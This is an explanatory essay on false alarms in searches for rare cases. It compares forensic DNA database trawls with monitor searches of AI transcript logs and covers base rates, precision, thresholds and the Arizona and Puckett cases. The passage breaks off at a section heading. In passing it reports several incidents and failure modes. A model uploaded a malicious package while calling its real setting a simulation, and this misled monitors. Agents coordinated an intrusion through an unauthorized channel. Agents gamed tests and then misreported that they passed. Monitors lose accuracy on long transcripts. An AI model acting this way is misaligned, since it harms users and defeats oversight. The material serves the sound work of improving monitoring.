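# Searching AI Logs for Rare Misbehavior: False Alarms and the DNA Database Dispute

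## DNA databases, AI logs and the terms needed to compare them

Forensic laboratories and AI developers both search large collections of records for something rare. A laboratory compares DNA from a crime scene with the stored profiles of millions of people to look for the person who left it. A developer runs software over the stored sessions of its AI models to look for the few in which a model deceived its users or sabotaged its work. Searching more records makes both more likely to find what they are looking for, but also more likely to flag an innocent person or a harmless session.

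In February 2024 the US national DNA database held about 17 million profiles from convicted offenders, 5 million from arrestees and 1.3 million from crime scenes, according to *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025* (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2025). AI logs can be even bigger. In one investigation in 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million records. Forensic statisticians have studied searches of large collections for much longer than AI developers have, but they have disagreed about whether a match means less when it comes from a database search. The legal scholar David Kaye (2008) wrote in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects* that this question has "divided the scientific community".

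### What a DNA match is

A forensic DNA profile is a short list of numbers describing a small part of the genome. Laboratories look at sites on the chromosomes where a short sequence, such as GATA, repeats several times in a row. Each site is called a locus (plural loci), and the number of repeats there, such as nine or eleven, varies from person to person. Everyone carries two copies of each locus, one from each parent, so each locus yields two numbers, which may be the same. A profile at six loci is a string of 12 numbers, and computers compare such strings far more easily than they compare fingerprints, as Kaye (2025) explains in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*.

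Laboratories have added loci over the years to make coincidences rarer. British laboratories began with six, moved to ten in 1999, and have used 16 in England and Wales since 2014, according to the Royal Society's *Forensic DNA analysis* (2025), a primer for judges. The FBI started with 13 and added seven in 2017. In Kaye's illustration, each locus has ten possible values, which allow 55 different pairs, so 13 loci allow 55^13, or about 42 billion trillion, profiles, compared with a US population of some 330 million. Still, some values are common and relatives share many of them, so Kaye calls it improbable, but not necessarily impossible, that two unrelated Americans have the same 13-locus profile.

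Two profiles match when they have the same numbers at every locus tested. The Royal Society lists three possible explanations for a match between a suspect and a crime-scene sample. The suspect may be the source of the DNA, the source may be someone else with the same profile, or somebody may have made a mistake, such as switching two samples.

The random match probability, p, is the chance that an unrelated innocent person has the crime-scene profile. It covers only coincidental matches. Analysts estimate it by measuring how common each value is in a population, calculating the chance of a match at each locus, and multiplying those chances. Oxford University Press' *Searching DNA databases* calls this the product rule. For example, if one person in ten shared the crime-scene pair at any given locus, p would be one in a million for six loci and one in 10 billion for ten. The definition specifies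 an unrelated person because a brother of the true source is much more likely to match.

The probability p does not account for laboratory error. According to the Royal Society, laboratories mishandle the sample or its records for fewer than 1 in 5,000 crime samples submitted to the national database. The Society expects a lower rate in cases that reach court, where scientists make further checks. Most of these errors would not implicate a particular innocent person, so the error rate is not directly comparable with p. But when p is one in a billion, an innocent person may well be more likely to match through laboratory error than by coincidence.

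Police can find a DNA match in two ways. If they already suspect someone, perhaps because a witness named him, they can make a single comparison between his DNA and the sample from the crime scene, and the result adds to an existing case. If they have a sample but no suspect, they can compare its profile with all n profiles in a database. A trawl is a search of a whole collection with no prior suspect, and a cold hit is a match that itself identifies the suspect. The FBI reported its first cold hit in July 1999, in a case that linked six sexual assaults in Washington, D.C., with three in Jacksonville, Florida.

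Trawls can also find look-alikes, people whose profiles do match the crime-scene sample, but by coincidence. Press coverage reposted in LCCSA's *In the Media*, a page from a London association of criminal solicitors, describes a Swindon man named Easton whom police arrested in 1999 for a burglary in Bolton. His profile, which was on the database because of a family dispute, matched the sample at six loci, which police called a "37 million to one chance". Easton told them that he had never been to Bolton and that his Parkinson's disease was so advanced he could barely dress himself. The case collapsed after a laboratory compared four more loci and found that they did not match.

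### What an AI log holds

A transcript is the stored record of one AI session, made up of the prompts and the model's written reasoning, actions and outputs. Many of the transcripts that worry developers come from agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software. These transcripts can be very long. In a set of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic examined in 2026, the models alternated between reasoning and action with no human turns, and each run contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. No company has the staff to read millions of such transcripts.

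A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads the transcripts first and marks any that look suspicious. Each mark is called a flag, whether or not it is correct. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how companies use monitors on the agents that do their internal work. This monitoring is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so it can uncover sabotage but cannot block it. Automatic filters then discard some of the flagged transcripts. A transcript that passes every filter is called a hit and goes to human reviewers, who judge whether the activity is concerning and decide what to do.

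The first stage can be crude. In Anthropic's large search, a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

A hit plays the same role in this process as a matching profile does in DNA work, but it is a judgment about a text, much of it written by the model under suspicion, rather than a comparison of numbers. During one of those cybersecurity tests, for example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Its reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, although the model was on the real internet. When Anthropic later tried new monitors on the incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to classify the incident as having no real consequences.

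### Four rates

In a hypothetical example, a monitor reads 1,001,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 contain some bad behavior and a million do not.

| | Contains the behavior | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 992,000 | 992,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

The base rate, b, is the share of all transcripts that contain the behavior, here just under 0.1%. Recall, r, is the share of transcripts with the behavior that the monitor flags (800 out of 1,000, or 80%). The false positive rate, f, is the share of transcripts without the behavior that it flags (8,000 out of a million, or 0.8%). Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behavior (800 out of 8,800, or about 9%).

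The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of innocent transcripts that get flagged, while precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain misbehavior. This monitor flags fewer than one in a hundred innocent transcripts, but ten of every eleven flags are false because innocent transcripts outnumber the others a thousand to one.

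Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as on the monitor. On a test set with 1,000 bad transcripts and only 1,000 innocent ones, the same monitor would flag 800 of the bad transcripts and about eight of the innocent ones, giving a precision of 99%. A developer who quoted that figure for real traffic would greatly overstate the monitor's precision. Doctors know this problem from screening for rare diseases. Teaching material from the Summer Institute in Statistical Genetics at the University of Washington compares such screening with DNA evidence, and warns that screening a whole population for a rare disease can do more harm than good, even with an accurate test.

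Recall is also hard to measure because nobody knows how many true cases real traffic contains. Developers instead write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of the kind of harm a misaligned model might do, and measure what share the monitor flags. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports this share for the monitor but not for the whole path to human review. If a monitor flags 80% of attacks and later filters keep three-quarters of those, only 60% reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI thinks outsiders can learn little from this if employees catch only the obvious cases.

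### Bayes' rule and the prosecutor's fallacy

The table shows what a flag is worth by counting. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting, and it works for DNA as well. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a flag, this ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate. For a clean DNA match, it is about 1/p, because the true source is almost certain to match and an unrelated innocent person matches with probability p. British laboratories cap the ratio they report at one billion.

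In the example, there is one bad transcript for every 1,000 innocent ones, so the prior odds that a transcript is bad are 1 to 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 0.8%, which is 100. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 10. A flagged transcript is therefore still probably innocent, with a 1 in 11 chance of being bad, the same 9% as the precision in the table.

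The same odds can arise in a courtroom. Suppose that N, the number of people who could be the source of a stain, is 1,001, and that no other evidence distinguishes between them. A crude DNA test always matches the true source and matches one innocent person in 100. The prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 1,000 and the likelihood ratio is 100, so the odds that a matching defendant is the source are 1 to 10. But the prosecutor tells the jury that because an innocent person has only a 1% chance of matching, there is a 99% chance that the defendant is guilty.

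The first half of that sentence is correct, but the second half does not follow from it. Among the 1,001 people, the test should match the true source and about ten others, so a person who matches is innocent about ten times in 11, or 91% of the time. The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the chance of a match given innocence (1%) for the chance of innocence given a match (91%). "Innocent" here means only "not the source". The source may have left DNA at the scene for a harmless reason, and the Royal Society warns that a person's DNA can even turn up on an object they never touched.

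An engineer can make the same mistake with a monitor by reasoning that a false positive rate of 0.8% makes each flag 99.2% likely to be real. With DNA, the mistake often does little harm because p is usually so small. When p is one in a billion, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become posterior odds of a million to 1, and the defendant is almost certainly the source. With a monitor whose likelihood ratio is 100, the same prior odds become only 1 to 10, so the flag is probably false.

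Running more tests increases the expected number of false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent tests will produce one on average, and at least one about 63% of the time. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. It arises when a laboratory compares DNA from one stain with many people's profiles, and when a developer checks one transcript for many kinds of misbehavior.

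## Estimating the number of false alarms before a search

A developer can estimate the number of false alarms before running a search, using the number of transcripts, the monitor's false positive rate, and the share of flags that later filters discard. These numbers mean little until the developer has written down what counts as a true case.

### What counts as a case

False alarms are easier to estimate for DNA laboratories because a match has an exact definition, so two analysts looking at the same clean profiles will agree on it. "Misaligned transcript" has no exact definition. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test from a codebase and then reports that all the tests pass. It may have cheated, or it may have misread an instruction to clear out old tests. Most reviewers will call the transcript misaligned if the agent's written reasoning contains a plan to hide the failure. Without that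 reasoning, reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same actions.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that "specification gaming", where a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing what the task intended, is often hard to tell from incompetence. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, their collection of 3,010 test items for monitors, they therefore counted a response as gaming only if two experts independently agreed, and kept only tasks for which they could build a clear good version and a clear bad one. These rules make the labels reliable, but they also remove borderline transcripts, and real logs contain an unknown number of those.

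Another approach is to define cases by the model's actions rather than its intentions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, covers actions that break the company's constitution for Claude or are otherwise plainly bad, even if the model did not intend to raise the risk of harm. But it excludes honest mistakes, so a reviewer still has to judge what the model was trying to do.

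The definition also has to cover transcripts in which a harmful act was requested or considered but never happened. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a transcript as innocent if the agent refuses a harmful request before acting on it. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of such refusals on most of the models tested. Anthropic, which worries about the model's own inclinations, wants its monitors to catch at least some transcripts in which the model considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. Whether a flag on an act that never happened is a false alarm can therefore depend on what the developer is looking for.

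Every stage of the search needs the same definition of misbehavior. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, and Anthropic would have liked to see both incidents. The first stage of its search flagged them, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behavior.

### A search of ten million transcripts

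Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, of which 10 contain the behavior. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags nine of the 10 true cases and about 100,000 of the 9,999,990 innocent transcripts. A second stage, perhaps a stronger model with more detailed instructions, rereads everything flagged and keeps 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

| | True cases | Innocent transcripts | Odds that a transcript is a true case |
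|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| After the monitor | 9 | 100,000 | 1 to 11,111 |
| After the second stage | 7.2 | 5,000 | 1 to 694 |

The second stage removes 95% of the false flags, but it still leaves the developer with 5,000 false alarms and about seven true cases. Any given hit is therefore almost certainly a false alarm.

Likelihood ratios give the same answer. The monitor's ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, and the second stage's is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Together they multiply the odds by 1,440, which turns 1 to 1,000,000 into 1 to 694.

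Multiplying the ratios is valid if the developer measured the 80% and the 5% on transcripts that the first stage had already flagged. If the developer measured them on ordinary transcripts, the calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that the second stage is no more likely to flag an innocent transcript when the first stage has flagged it. Two stages built on similar models may well make the same mistakes, in which case more than 5,000 false alarms will remain.

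Adding a third and a fourth stage as good as the second would cut the false alarms to 250 and then to about 12. It would also reduce the true cases found to 5.8 and then to 4.6, so the search would miss more than half of the cases it was looking for. The independence assumption also becomes less plausible with each stage, because the innocent transcripts that survive are the ones that look most like misconduct.

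The developer can estimate the monitor's 1% false positive rate by running it on a random sample of real traffic. A sample of 10,000 transcripts has only about a 1% chance of including even one true case, so practically every flag is false and the flag rate is the false positive rate. The monitor should flag about 100 of them, give or take 20 by chance, so the forecast for the full search is 80,000 to 120,000 false alarms. The developer needs a larger sample to forecast how many false alarms will survive both stages, because only about five of the 10,000 transcripts would get through.

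The pipeline will produce about 5,000 false alarms whether the log holds one true case or 1,000, but its precision would be about 0.01% with one true case and 13% with 1,000. A developer can therefore predict the reviewers' workload quite well before a search while having little idea what share of the alarms will be true cases.

### How much Anthropic's monitors flag

The rates in the example are close to real ones. Anthropic describes two monitors that review the company's internal traffic after the fact, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only the model's outputs, including its reasoning, and flags 1.2% of them. The other also reads the prompts. An early version of this second monitor flagged 0.3% of its traffic, and the current version, which reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, flags 1%. These flag rates include any true cases, so they are not exactly false positive rates,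 but the two are nearly the same if misbehavior is rare.

The monitors cover only part of the traffic. The first covers all outputs with reasoning from the most common scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and 5% of the other outputs that have reasoning and show signs of tool use. The second covers a quarter of the traffic from the common scaffolds in which the model takes actions, much smaller samples of other traffic, and whatever the first monitor flagged. Random sampling removes true cases and false alarms in the same proportion, so it saves work but does not improve precision. Anthropic compares the gaps in its coverage to a fixed reduction in recall. In August, Anthropic was still running two offline monitors over samples of its traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later assessment.

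A second stage then filters out common sources of false positives. For the monitor that reads prompts, this stage discards 95% of the flags, and in a small test it kept four of five planted transcripts. Another tool summarizes what is left and picks out the most concerning actions. About 30 summaries a week reach a researcher, and Anthropic says its staff read around 50 transcripts a week by hand.

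If a search flags 1% of 10 million transcripts and a filter removes 95% of those flags, 5,000 hits remain, as in the example. Reading them at 50 a week would take almost two years. A low flag rate does not help much when the log is big enough. The crude first scan in Anthropic's large search kept only 1.9% of the transcripts, which still left 9.2 million.

Because staff can read only a few hits, the final ranking matters as much as the filters before it. If they picked 50 of the 5,000 hits at random, they would find an average of 0.07 true cases, or about one case in every 14 batches. They can do much better only if the summarizing tool ranks the true cases in the top 1% of hits. The 95% figure doesn't show that it does, because a filter can be good at removing routine false alarms but poor at ranking the strange ones that remain.

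### Longer transcripts

Anthropic runs its monitor many times within a single long transcript, so its 1% rate applies to each piece of traffic, not to each transcript. This again creates a multiple comparisons problem, since 100 independent checks at 1% each would flag 63% of transcripts that contain no misbehavior. Errors on the same transcript are probably correlated, which lowers this figure. Still, a developer who multiplies the rate per check by the number of transcripts could underestimate the number of false alarms many times over.

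A monitor can instead read the whole transcript at once, but long transcripts cause problems for this method too. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used transcripts in which an agent reads a user's email, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. They made pairs that were identical except that one version contained a violation, such as a payment to a slightly misspelled address, and padded both versions with irrelevant emails and file searches. Seven Claude models then scored each transcript for suspicion from one to five. Beyond about 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), standard monitors tended to rate the innocent versions at least as suspicious as the bad ones.

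The same researchers found a partial remedy, in which one model extracted a neutral list of the relevant events and a second model judged only that list. For most kinds of violation, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points between bad and innocent transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. However, the padding was artificial and the newest monitors tested were Claude 4.5 models, so the 30,000-token limit is unlikely to apply to every monitor now in use.

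Long transcripts can also make monitors miss dangerous actions. Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* that transcripts from coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas earlier benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000. They found that frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, overlooked dangerous actions more often as transcripts grew, the opposite of the excess suspicion found in the other experiment. Both errors make a flag weaker evidence, but only excess suspicion gives reviewers more flags to check. Developers have no standard way to correct for transcript length, and the size of the effect varies by model. According to *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short sessions did not predict the drop.

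The safest course is to measure the false positive rate separately for short and long transcripts. Suppose that 9 million of the 10 million transcripts are short, and that the monitor flags 0.5% of the innocent short transcripts and 5.5% of the innocent long ones. It would raise 45,000 false alarms on short transcripts and 55,000 on long ones, an overall rate of 1%. If agents take on bigger jobs and the number of long transcripts doubles to 2 million out of 10 million, the total rises to 150,000, even though the monitor's rate for each length is unchanged. A forecast based on the overall 1% rate would still be 100,000.

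### Why benchmark precision does not carry over

In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues paired each of 1,505 bad responses with an innocent one, so half of the items are violations. The monitor in the running example would have a precision of 99% on this benchmark, compared with 0.009% in the search of 10 million transcripts.

The benchmark's designers report a miss rate (one minus recall) and a false alarm rate (the false positive rate) instead of relying on precision. Unlike precision, neither rate depends on how many violations the benchmark contains. Across 22 language models, they found that monitors with fewer misses generally raised more false alarms. Pramod and colleagues likewise reject the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, because a benchmark's designers set the share of bad transcripts far above what a developer would see in practice.

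They report recall at a false positive rate of no more than 10%. One of their better monitors caught 94% of attacks in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and 99.7% of attacks in which a tool result, such as an email, contains a malicious instruction. These figures are impressive, but in a log of 10 million transcripts, a 10% false positive rate means a million false alarms. The 2% limit in earlier work they cite would still mean 200,000.

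Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random bad transcript above a random innocent one. It does not depend on the base rate either, but it averages over every possible threshold. A search for something that occurs once in a million transcripts can use only the strictest thresholds, which flag hardly any innocent transcripts. A monitor with an excellent AUC may do badly at those thresholds.

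False positive rates carry over from a benchmark to real traffic better than precision does, but only if the benchmark's innocent transcripts resemble that traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on automated defenses against deception, points out that designers often choose difficult innocent cases, which makes a defense's false positive rate look higher than it would be on typical traffic. A benchmark can also make the rate look too low if it leaves out the long, messy sessions that cause false alarms. Measuring the rate on a sample of the developer's own traffic avoids both errors.

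The same paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. In its example, a defense stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of innocent interactions. If 1% of 100,000 interactions are attacks, the defense stops 900 attacks and makes 990 mistakes, for a precision of 48%. If only 0.1% are attacks, precision falls to about 8%, and the defense would have to cut its mistakes tenfold to restore the earlier precision. The paper also suggests checking only the highest-stakes decisions, since attacks make up a larger share of those. A developer searching logs could similarly start with sessions in which the agent had access to sensitive systems.

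### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors give each transcript a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a transcript is flagged. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses.

Reviewers' capacity limits the acceptable false positive rate. If staff can read only 500 hits from the 10 million transcripts, the rate for the whole pipeline can be at most 0.005%, a tenth of the rate in the example. The developer can score a sample of ordinary traffic and pick the threshold that only 0.005% of it exceeds. Pramod and colleagues set thresholds from innocent transcripts because a developer can do this without knowing how common misuse is. However, the sample must be large. With 100,000 transcripts, only five would exceed the threshold, and a few odd ones could move it considerably.

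Some monitors have no usable threshold. If a monitor scores transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of innocent ones a 10, its false positive rate is at least 2% at any threshold that flags anything. Pramod and colleagues tested two monitors whose false positive rates on malicious tool instructions could not go below 63% and 86%.

The threshold should also depend on the cost of missing a true case. Reading a hit is worthwhile if the chance that it is a true case, multiplied by the cost of missing one, exceeds the cost of reading it. In the example, about one hit in 695 is real, so a miss has to cost more than about 695 times as much as a reading. If each reading costs $50, reading all the hits costs about $250,000 and finds seven cases. That is roughly $35,000 per case, which anyone worried about sabotage of a frontier model would probably consider a low price.

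The average cost per case can be misleading when choosing a threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would add 10,000 hits and one more true case. The average would rise to about $92,000, but finding the extra case would cost $500,000, which is the figure to compare with the harm of missing it.

False alarms take up reviewers' time and can also make them less careful. *ScopeJudge* (2026) evaluates monitors that check hacking agents' actions before they happen. A miss lets the agent exceed its permitted targets, and a false alarm asks a human to approve a legitimate action. Too many requests lead to approval fatigue. The paper therefore recommends two settings, one that keeps recall high at low cost and one that raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply. People who read old transcripts can tire in the same way and may dismiss the one real case among 700 hits.

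A threshold that suits routine traffic could be badly wrong for the unusual sessions that a developer most wants to check. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, had AI agents exchange messages in simulated workplace tasks and asked monitors to warn of rule-breaking before it happened. He set the monitors' thresholds on neutral episodes, then applied them to episodes in which the agents had incentives or were under pressure. GPT-6 Astra's warnings were all correct, but it caught only 1% of violations. Gemini 4 Argon caught 66%, and 81% of its warnings were correct. Predicting an action is harder than finding it in a log, and monitors that saw the action were almost always right when they raised a warning.

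In the experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 649 of 4,200 episodes. Its precision was 76% with refusals excluded and 25% with each refusal counted as a warning. A developer should decide how to count refusals before the search, or the forecast could be wrong by thousands of flags.

### The Arizona matches

A forecast of false alarms also depends on counting comparisons correctly, which was the central issue in a famous argument about DNA. In 2001 an Arizona analyst named Troyer and her colleagues reported that two people in the state's offender database matched at nine of 13 loci. Bicka Barlow, a California lawyer, heard about the match. The police had found her client through a nine-locus cold hit, and the prosecutor had put the odds of a coincidence at 1 in 108 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). Barlow subpoenaed a full search of the Arizona database for similar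 pairs.

The database held 65,493 profiles, and the search found 122 pairs that matched at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at 11 and one at 12. The mathematician Keith Devlin calculated that about one profile in 228 matched another at nine or more loci, and thought this dramatically contradicted the tiny probabilities that experts quoted in court.

Brenner (2007) replied in *Arizona DNA Database Matches* that Devlin had confused the number of profiles with the number of pairs. Comparing every profile with every other takes 65,493 × 65,492 / 2 comparisons, or about 2.1 billion. Each pair could match at any nine of the 13 loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine, which gives 1.5 trillion opportunities for a nine-locus match. Two unrelated people match at a typical locus about once in 13.66 tries, so the chance that they match at nine particular loci and differ at the other four is about one in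 22 billion. Dividing 1.5 trillion by 22 billion gives 68 expected matching pairs.

| Loci matched | Pairs found | Expected if everyone is unrelated (Brenner) | Expected with a generous allowance for shared ancestry (Weir) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 122 | 68 | 538 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.05 | about 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.0006 | about 0 |

The last column adds up figures from Weir (2007). *The Rarity of DNA Profiles* assumes that people in the same population share more distant ancestry than the simplest model allows, and it sets the amount at a value Weir considered very conservative for court purposes. The 122 pairs that matched at nine loci fall between the two forecasts, so that count is not evidence that the product rule is off by orders of magnitude. The simplest model does fail at 11 and 12 loci, but ABA Journal's *Are DNA Tests as Accurate as We Thought?* reports that those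 two pairs were relatives.

Transcripts can resemble one another, as the DNA profiles of relatives do. A developer may run the same task thousands of times, and if something innocent in the instructions sets off the monitor, it can do so in every run. False alarms then come in large clusters, and the actual total may differ from the forecast by much more than it would if each alarm were independent. However, a reviewer who understands one false alarm in a cluster can often dismiss the rest.

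In *Solving the Arizona search problem by imputation*, Lappo and Rosenberg (2024) call any comparison of all the pairs in a database an "Arizona search". Such a search can test whether the probabilities quoted in court fit real profiles, but outside researchers in the United States have not gained access to the forensic databases to run one. AI developers hold their own logs, so they can check a forecast of false alarms against a pilot search.

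An ordinary trawl needs a different calculation because it looks for one particular profile. Weir explains the difference with birthdays. Among 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is just over 50%, because 23 people make 253 pairs. The chance that at least one of the other 22 shares your birthday is only about 6%. Likewise, comparing one crime-scene profile with the Arizona database takes 65,493 comparisons, not 2.1 billion. If the sample yielded only nine loci, a match would have to be at those nine, so the factor of 715 no longer applies. On Brenner's average figures, the chance of a coincidental match somewhere in the database would be about 1 in 250,000. The 122 pairs therefore do not mean that a nine-locus cold hit is likely to be a coincidence.

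In most searches of AI logs, as in an ordinary trawl, the monitor reads each transcript once, so doubling the number of transcripts roughly doubles the number of false alarms. But a developer looking for agents that cooperate may need to compare transcripts or messages in pairs, and doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Chidichimo recounts that during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an intrusion, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Comparing each of those with every other would take about 2.4 billion comparisons, slightly more than in Arizona. If one innocent pair in a million looked like coordination, the search would produce about 2,400 false alarms.

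## Discounting a match by the size of the search

The expected number of false alarms describes a whole search, but a jury or a reviewer has to judge a single hit. In the 1990s, two committees of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the size of the search should reduce the weight given to a hit. They considered a match found by searching a DNA database to be weaker evidence than the same match with someone the police already suspected.

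The best reason for this view is that searching a database produces many more false matches than testing a single suspect. Suppose p is one in a million. If the police test one innocent suspect for each of 100 crimes, the chance of any false match is only 1 in 10,000. If they instead run the 100 crime-scene profiles through a database of 300,000 people, none of whom committed the crimes, they should expect about 30 false matches. An expert who tells every jury "one in a million" doesn't convey this difference.

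Such false matches happen. Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) describes a 2004 case in which Chicago detectives investigating a string of burglaries ran a six-locus profile through the Illinois database. It matched a woman who had been in jail at the time.

### The case of John Puckett

In December 1972 a man sexually assaulted and killed Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. The police charged nobody, but they kept a slide of the attacker's sperm. When the city's crime laboratory tested the slide three decades later, the sample had deteriorated so badly that analysts could identify only five and a half of the usual 13 loci. California required at least seven for a database search, so the laboratory added inconclusive readings from two more, one of which had three possible interpretations.

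The police then searched a database of 338,000 convicted sex offenders and violent criminals, and the only match was John Puckett. He was about 70 by then and had not been a suspect in 1972. He had pleaded guilty in 1977 to two rapes and a sexual assault, but he said he had never seen Sylvester, and none of the fingerprints from her apartment were his. The original lead suspect, who had escaped from a mental hospital and assaulted another woman four blocks away, had died in 1978.

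At the trial in 2008, the jury heard that the random match probability was 1 in 1.1 million. The prosecutor pointed out that California had 18 million residents in 1972, about half of them men. He argued that only eight or nine people in the state could have committed the crime, and that Puckett was one of them. The three women from the 1977 case also testified about what Puckett had done to them.

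The jury did not hear that the police had found Puckett through a database search. His lawyers included Bicka Barlow, who had subpoenaed the Arizona matches. They wanted to tell the jury that, given the size of the database, the chance of a coincidental match was about one in three. The judge called this figure "essentially irrelevant" and excluded it. During deliberations the jurors asked how Puckett had become a person of interest, and the judge told them not to speculate. *Guilt by the Numbers* (Humes, 2009) reports that the judge also asked both sides to agree to give the jury the one-in-three figure after all, but that the lawyers could not settle on the wording.

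The jury convicted Puckett of first-degree murder. One juror told reporters that hearing the other figure "would have changed a lot of things".

### The 1992 proposal to test new loci

The first committee's report, the National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992), contrasts two ways of reaching a match. Police who already have a suspect test one hypothesis, that he left the DNA. A laboratory that searches a database "fishes through the databank, trying out many hypotheses". If one person in 10,000 has the crime-scene profile, a search of 1,000 innocent people has about a 10% chance of finding at least one match.

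The committee wanted the police to treat a cold hit only as a lead. The match would give them legal grounds to take a blood sample from the suspect, and the laboratory would compare this sample with the crime-scene DNA at loci that it had not used in the search. If those matched too, the expert could tell the jury how rare the profile was at the new loci, but not at the original ones.

The committee's reason was selection bias. A search picks people because they match at the first set of loci, so everyone it picks matches there, whether guilty or innocent. The new loci play no part in the choice, so an innocent person will match at those only by coincidence, just like an innocent person whom the police suspected for some other reason.

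The rule can discard a lot of evidence. Donnelly and Friedman, who oppose any discount, give an example in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (1999) in which p is 1 in 10 million at the loci used for the search and 1 in a million at the new loci. If the two sets are independent, the chance that an unrelated person matches at all of them is 1 in 10 trillion, but the jury would hear only the 1 in a million figure.

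The loss is worst when the crime-scene sample is too small or degraded for more testing. In Puckett's case, the laboratory had used every locus it could read, and testing had destroyed the sample. Under the 1992 rule, the jury would have heard no DNA statistic. The police took a second sample from Puckett, which matched his database entry. That made a mix-up in the database unlikely, but it could not rule out a coincidental match, because the attacker's DNA could not be tested further.

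In defending another of its cautious rules, the National Research Council predicted that PCR, a method of copying tiny amounts of DNA, would probably eliminate such shortages. Puckett's case suggests this was too optimistic for old samples.

*Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the second committee's 1996 report for the National Academies, describes a further problem with the 1992 rule. Police want to search with many loci so that they don't have to investigate several innocent people who match, but under the rule, every locus that helps to narrow the search can't be used at trial. *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)*, a post on the statistics blog *Probably?*, adds that experts would have to decide which loci to search with and which to hold back, a somewhat subjective choice that could affect the strength of the case.

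### The 1996 proposal to multiply by n

The second committee would let the jury hear about the original match, but with a less impressive number. To explain why, it compared each profile in a database to one round of tossing 20 coins. If you toss 20 coins once and all land heads, you have good reason to suspect the coins, because fair ones would do this only about once in a million tries. If you repeat the round five million times, you will almost certainly see 20 heads at some point, even with fair coins.

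It then considered how likely a search is to find a match when neither the source nor a close relative is in the database. If each innocent person matches independently with probability p, the chance that none of the n people match is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one match is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is never more than np, and when np is small the two are almost equal. For example, if p is one in a million and the database holds 1,000 people, np is one in a thousand. A match would then be very surprising if the source were not in the database, so the committee took a match as a reason to conclude that the source was in it. If np is close to one, a match would not be surprising whether or not the source was in the database.

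The committee therefore recommended the np rule, under which an expert multiplies p by n, the number of profiles searched, and reports the result. Only relevant profiles count, so in a search for the source of semen, n is the number of men in the database.

The product np is the number of coincidental matches to expect from a database that does not contain the source. It is not a probability, and for a large enough database it can be two or 20. In an example from Probably?, p is 1 in 10 and the database has 10 profiles, so np is one, but the formula above gives a 65% chance of at least one match.

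The 1992 committee had considered and rejected a numerical correction of this kind. Such a correction requires accurate estimates of how common each profile is, and the committee doubted that laboratories could get them from the small population samples available. If the true p is ten times the estimate, the true np is also ten times the estimate.

### Stockmarr's derivation

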